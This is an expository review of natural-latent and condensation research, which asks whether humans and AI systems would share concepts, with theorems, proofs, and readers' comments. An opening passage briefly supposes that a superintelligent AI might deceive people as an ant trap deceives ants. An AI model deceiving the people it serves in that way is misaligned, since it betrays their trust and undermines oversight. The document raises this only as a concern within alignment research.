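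If concepts depend on what they are for, minds with different goals may not share them. Another reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* gave honesty as an example. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but we don't usually call the person who set it dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as creatures we communicate with. A superintelligent AI might think of people the same way.

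Whether different minds share these variables matters for the authors' approach to alignment, which is to search an AI system's internal concepts for a suitable goal and then direct the system towards it. A reader of *The Plan* argued that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the design of the human mind, so they might not be natural for an AI system with a different design. Another reader replied that a humanlike design would make a system more likely to have our concepts, but wouldn't make the right one any easier to find.

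A comment on the March 2024 post illustrates this second difficulty. Even if "good" is a natural concept, "seems good but is actually bad" may be natural too. Someone searching an AI system for "good" would then have to distinguish it from the other concept and from every mixture of the two. The commenter thought this would be easy for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for "human values". Wentworth and Lorell did not reply.

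## Translation between two agents: theorems and proofs from mid-2024 to 2026

Wentworth and Lorell hardly mention AI systems in the March 2024 post, and their examples of nonhuman minds are usually aliens. They explained the use for AI two months later, in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often try to replace a network with a simpler circuit that does the same job. Wentworth and Lorell think most of the value for alignment lies in the harder task of matching variables inside the network with the things in the world that people have concepts for. A system that pursued human goals would also have to build its own goals out of the matching variables, rather than just keep a separate record of what people mean by "friend".

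In September 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a paper with a theorem about when such a match is certain to exist.

### A guarantee that covers any Bob

Suppose Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every state of two parts of the world, X1 and X2. Alice uses a latent L and Bob uses a latent M, and both latents mediate between the parts. Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that its value determines the value of L. The theorem is that she can be sure of this if and only if L is a natural latent, which here means that each part alone determines the value of L.

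The "if" half follows by the same reasoning as the short 2023 proof. L is a function of X1 and also of X2, and M mediates between X1 and X2, so each value of M allows only one value of L.

The "only if" half needs a separate argument. Bob can use X1 as his latent, because X1 trivially mediates between X1 and X2. For Alice's guarantee to cover this case, L must be a function of X1. Bob can also use X2, so L must be a function of X2 too. These two requirements are the redundancy condition, and L mediates by assumption, so L is natural.

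In the green-lines example, Alice could rely on the lines whatever latent Bob used, but she could not rely on her whole picture if Bob's latent was his own picture.

The result depends on Alice knowing nothing about Bob's choice. If both happened to use Alice's whole picture, they could translate perfectly without a natural latent. Concepts that aren't natural latents can therefore translate well between particular minds, but Alice would have to examine Bob's model to find out whether they do.

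With approximation, the guarantee becomes

H(L|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(L|X1) + H(L|X2)

where H(L|M) is the uncertainty about L that remains, on average, for someone who knows M. If Bob's latent mediates to within 0.03 bits, and either part fixes Alice's latent to within 0.05 bits, then someone who knows Bob's latent lacks at most 0.13 bits of Alice's. Bob's latent may still contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't.

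Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to scientific theories. Suppose a concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world that the current theory predicts correctly. Any later theory that makes the same predictions about those parts, and whose variables explain all the interaction between them, must contain the concept in some form. Scientists could use the two conditions to check which of their concepts are likely to outlast a theory.

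### A person and an AI system

Suppose Alice is a person and Bob is an AI system. They only have to make the same predictions about X1 and X2. A reader of *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AI systems can learn from data that people can't learn much from. The authors replied that this was fine as long as the two agreed about the relevant parts.

A system that predicts much better than people will disagree with them about many things, though. The "if" half still holds under some of these disagreements, because it requires only that Bob's latent mediate under his own probabilities and that he accept that both parts determine the same value of L. Suppose a person can recognise a dog from its face or its bark, and an AI system has also found subtle links between faces and barks that people have missed. The system needs a larger latent to account for those links, but that latent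 must still determine whether the animal is a dog. The guarantee fails if the system expects the two signs to disagree, perhaps because it predicts that many of the barks come from loudspeakers.

The person and the system must also divide the world into the same parts. This is easy when the parts are the first and second halves of a video. It is harder for dogs in general, because the person and the system would first have to agree on which animals are dogs.

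The last assumption, that Bob's latent mediates between the parts, meaning it explains all the interaction between them, is easy to satisfy in a way that makes the theorem useless. After a language model reads the first half of a text, it predicts the second half from its internal activations, so by its own probabilities all its activations together mediate between the halves. By the theorem, they determine any natural latent over the two halves. But the first half alone already determines that latent, and the activations may contain a copy of the first half. To learn something from the theorem, a researcher has to find a small set of activations that mediates between the halves.

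Even a small set may be hard to read, because L is a function of M but the theorem doesn't limit how complicated that function is. For example, if Bob stored X1 in encrypted form, his latent would mediate as well as X1 does and would still determine Alice's latent, but she would need the key to recover hers from it.

The theorem also leaves open which word, or which set of activations, refers to which latent over which parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell call this "the hard work" that the agents still have to do. As encouraging evidence, they cite that researchers have extracted many features from neural networks that people can interpret, and have had some success in merging separate networks. This suggests that concepts converge, but it doesn't test mediation or redundancy. No direct test of these two conditions inside a trained network has turned up from 2025 or 2026.

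### Fog and goosebumps

The 2025 theorem uses a stricter kind of natural latent than the 2023 mathematics does. A reader illustrated the difference in a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, an August 2025 post by Wentworth and Lorell (∃ means "there exists").

Suppose a bathroom is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 11 to 18. Below 15 degrees, the mirror fogs and you get goosebumps. Once you know the temperature, the mirror gives no information about your skin, so the temperature mediates between them. Once you see the mirror, your skin gives no further information about the temperature, so the temperature also meets the redundancy condition of 2023. But you still don't know the temperature, because the mirror provides only one of its 3 bits of entropy.

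The temperature is a stochastic natural latent. Whether the room is below 15 degrees is a deterministic one, because the mirror or the goosebumps alone will settle it. The two kinds differ only in redundancy:

| | Stochastic | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | I(X1;X2\|L) ≤ ε | I(X1;X2\|L) ≤ ε |
| Redundancy | I(L;X1\|X2) ≤ ε and I(L;X2\|X1) ≤ ε | H(L\|X1) ≤ ε and H(L\|X2) ≤ ε |

The exact temperature has a redundancy error of zero under the stochastic definition and 2 bits under the deterministic one. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because once X1 is known, X2 can't provide more information about L than is still missing.

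In the stochastic version, each of L, X1 and X2 mediates between the other two. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this makes such latents relatively easy to look for in data, because a researcher can search for sets of three variables with this property.

For translation, though, Wentworth and Lorell want deterministic latents. A stochastic latent can contain noise, like the rainfall in Honolulu that Alice might add to the bias of a coin, and Bob can't recover that noise from his own latent. The 2023 theorem therefore concerns only what the latents imply about the parts, and it needs the resampling step to compare them. With deterministic latents, each agent's latent is a function of the other's. Wentworth and Lorell recall that an earlier paper of theirs used stochastic latents and had an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it.

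But the deterministic conditions are harder to meet, so requiring them might exclude many useful latents. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that it wouldn't, because wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists with an error of similar size.

### A proof lost and recovered

When the errors are zero, the conjecture is easy to prove. If an exact natural latent exists, the possible states of X1 and X2 fall into separate blocks. Each state of either variable belongs to one block, and the two variables are independent within a block. The block's label is then a deterministic natural latent. In the bathroom example, the blocks are "fog and goosebumps" and "neither".

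In the approximate case, the blocks have no clear boundaries between them, as with two batches of coin flips. In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that covers this case. They wanted the deterministic error to be at most about two or three times the stochastic error.

Nobody claimed the money, and in August they announced a proof of their own, with a factor of 9. In the bathroom, it would work roughly as follows:

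- Discard the true temperature and draw a new one at random from those that fit the state of the mirror. Skin then adds nothing about the new temperature to what the mirror provides.
- Adjust this latent until no error can shrink without another growing.
- Merge all values of the latent that give the same probabilities for the mirror. The foggy temperatures become one value and the clear ones another.

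Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty. Instead, they studied the published proof, hoping to improve the factor, and after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw. The random redraw can increase the errors by much more than Wentworth and Lorell had thought. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until they showed that the increase has no limit. The translation theorem didn't depend on this proof, because it assumes a deterministic latent. But it was again unclear how much that assumption excluded.

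In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Harwood and Gillen (2026) described their attempts to prove the conjecture. They compared the sum of the three deterministic errors with the sum of the three stochastic errors. For parts with two equally likely values each, they came close to a proof that the smallest deterministic sum is at most about 1.82 times the smallest stochastic sum. Long computer searches over other small distributions found no larger ratio.

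They also looked at simple deterministic latents that are always available. A constant has a total error of I(X1;X2) because it explains none of the dependence between X1 and X2. A copy of X1 mediates perfectly but has an error of H(X1|X2), because X2 may not determine it, and a copy of X2 has an error of H(X2|X1). In many small cases, the best of these three had close to the lowest possible error. A reader showed that they aren't enough in general. If X1 and X2 are strings of 200 random bits that share their first 100 bits, each of the three latents has an error of 100 bits, while the shared bits are a natural latent with no error.

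Lorell announced a new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with AI models. The models wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. For any two parts with finitely many states, there is a deterministic function D of the parts such that, for every latent L,

I(X1;X2|D) + H(D|X1) + H(D|X2) ≤ C · [I(X1;X2|L) + I(L;X1|X2) + I(L;X2|X1)]

where C is the same number for all distributions. In Lorell's proof, C is 1,771.

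AI models sometimes prove a slightly different statement from the one a person had in mind. In this case, a reader had already independently written the conjecture in Lean, and Lorell's proof covers that version too with a little extra code.

The size of C matters in practice. For example, the bias of a coin can serve as the stochastic latent for the two halves of a thousand flips. Mediation is exact and each redundancy error is about half a bit, so the stochastic errors total about 1 bit. The theorem then guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1,771 bits. But a constant latent has a total error of only 3.4 bits, which is the information the two halves share. The theorem's bound improves on that only if C is below about 3.4.

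Readers soon lowered C to 698 and then to 96, again with proofs in Lean. One of these readers also proved that C can't be lower than about 1.95, slightly above the largest ratio that Harwood and Gillen had found. Lorell expects the true value to be between 2 and 5. Another Lean proof extends the result to any number of parts, with a bound that depends on how many there are. It covers the weak and strong forms of redundancy and everything in between.

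A stronger theorem that one reader hoped for, in which the deterministic latent must mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, is false. Suppose X1 is a fair coin and X2 matches it 89 per cent of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X1 with 1 per cent probability and otherwise reveals nothing. It mediates slightly better than a constant and has a redundancy error of 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that mediates better than a constant has a redundancy error of at least 0.5 bits, a hundred times as much. Lowering the probability of revealing X1 can make this ratio arbitrarily large.

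Lorell hasn't written the proof out in prose and describes it as unfit for others to read. The proof doesn't show how to find D, so someone with a stochastic latent knows that a deterministic one exists but not what it is. One reader who used a lot of computing time on the problem doubted that it mattered much to the wider programme.

### The next foothold

By the end of 2025, before the new proof, Wentworth and Lorell had moved their main effort elsewhere. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, they call natural latents a "major foothold" on the problem of natural abstraction, and perhaps the only rigorous one so far. They also note that the theory identifies the information that distant parts of a system share, but explains little about how a mind should represent it. The theory may pick out pressure and temperature as the variables for a gas, but it doesn't supply the gas law that connects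 them.

They also want to approach the problem from the side of the mind, by training networks on data from the physical world and working out how patterns in the data end up inside the networks. They describe this side as "much more wide open".

Some readers thought even this assessment was too generous. One objected that the March 2024 post groups very different things together, such as a particular rigid object and a category like "tree". Another guessed that at least 10,000 people had contributed as much to the understanding of concepts, but the first reader strongly disputed this.

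### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation goes further on how to divide information into separate concepts. Abram Demski explains it in a review, *Condensation*, with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches.

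Suppose a visitor can ask what Alice's picture looks like, what Bob's looks like, or both. The green lines take ten pages to describe, and each set of purple lines takes five. If one notebook contains everything, the clerk has to fetch 20 pages even for a visitor who asks about one picture. If each picture has its own complete notebook, the clerk fetches 15 pages for one question but 30 for both. The best arrangement has three notebooks, one with both tags for the green lines and one for each set of purple lines. The clerk then fetches only the pages needed, which is 15 for one question and 20 for both.

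In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents and the questions are observables. Each latent belongs to a group of one or more observables. The score of a set of observables is the total entropy of all the latents that contribute to any of them. Each latent counts only for the entropy it adds to the latents that belong to larger groups. The score can't be lower than the entropy of the observables themselves. If the two are equal for every possible set, the condensation is perfect.

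Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same observables correspond. For any group of observables, the group's latent and the latents for all larger groups containing it together hold the same information in both condensations. Approximately perfect condensations correspond approximately, though some of the information may end up in neighbouring latents.

The natural latent over the two pictures is the notebook with both tags. More generally, a natural latent in the strong sense yields a condensation with one latent for the whole group and one for what is left of each observable. Conversely, all the latents in a condensation that contribute to more than one member of a group together form a natural latent over that group, at least in the weak sense. The agreement between two natural latents is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem. Condensation can also represent the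 hierarchy that trees seemed to need, with one latent for all trees, another for firs and another for acacias.

Condensation, like natural latents, has trouble with information that exists only in a combination of variables. Suppose the observables are two fair coins and a record of whether they landed differently. Any two of these are independent, so the way to answer single questions using the fewest bits is to store the three answers separately, at one bit each. Answering all three questions together then takes three bits, although the answers contain only two bits of information. No perfect or nearly perfect condensation exists in this case. Demski adds that the theory ignores the computation needed to work out an answer from the stored information, and that its rule for retrieving that information seems artificial.

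In *Condensation: Motivation and Definitions*, Harwood (2026) calls Eisenstat's paper "pretty hard-going" and begins a series that works through its definitions and theorems with examples. Demski thinks many more examples are needed to check whether the best condensations match the concepts people find meaningful.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's approach too objective, because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would rather explain how minds come to share concepts without assuming that there is one. He also avoids calling the starting variables "observables", because dividing experience into variables already imposes a point of view. But Demski points out that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference. Once the starting variables are fixed, if a perfect condensation exists, the mathematics too picks out one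 correct set of latents, apart from relabelling.
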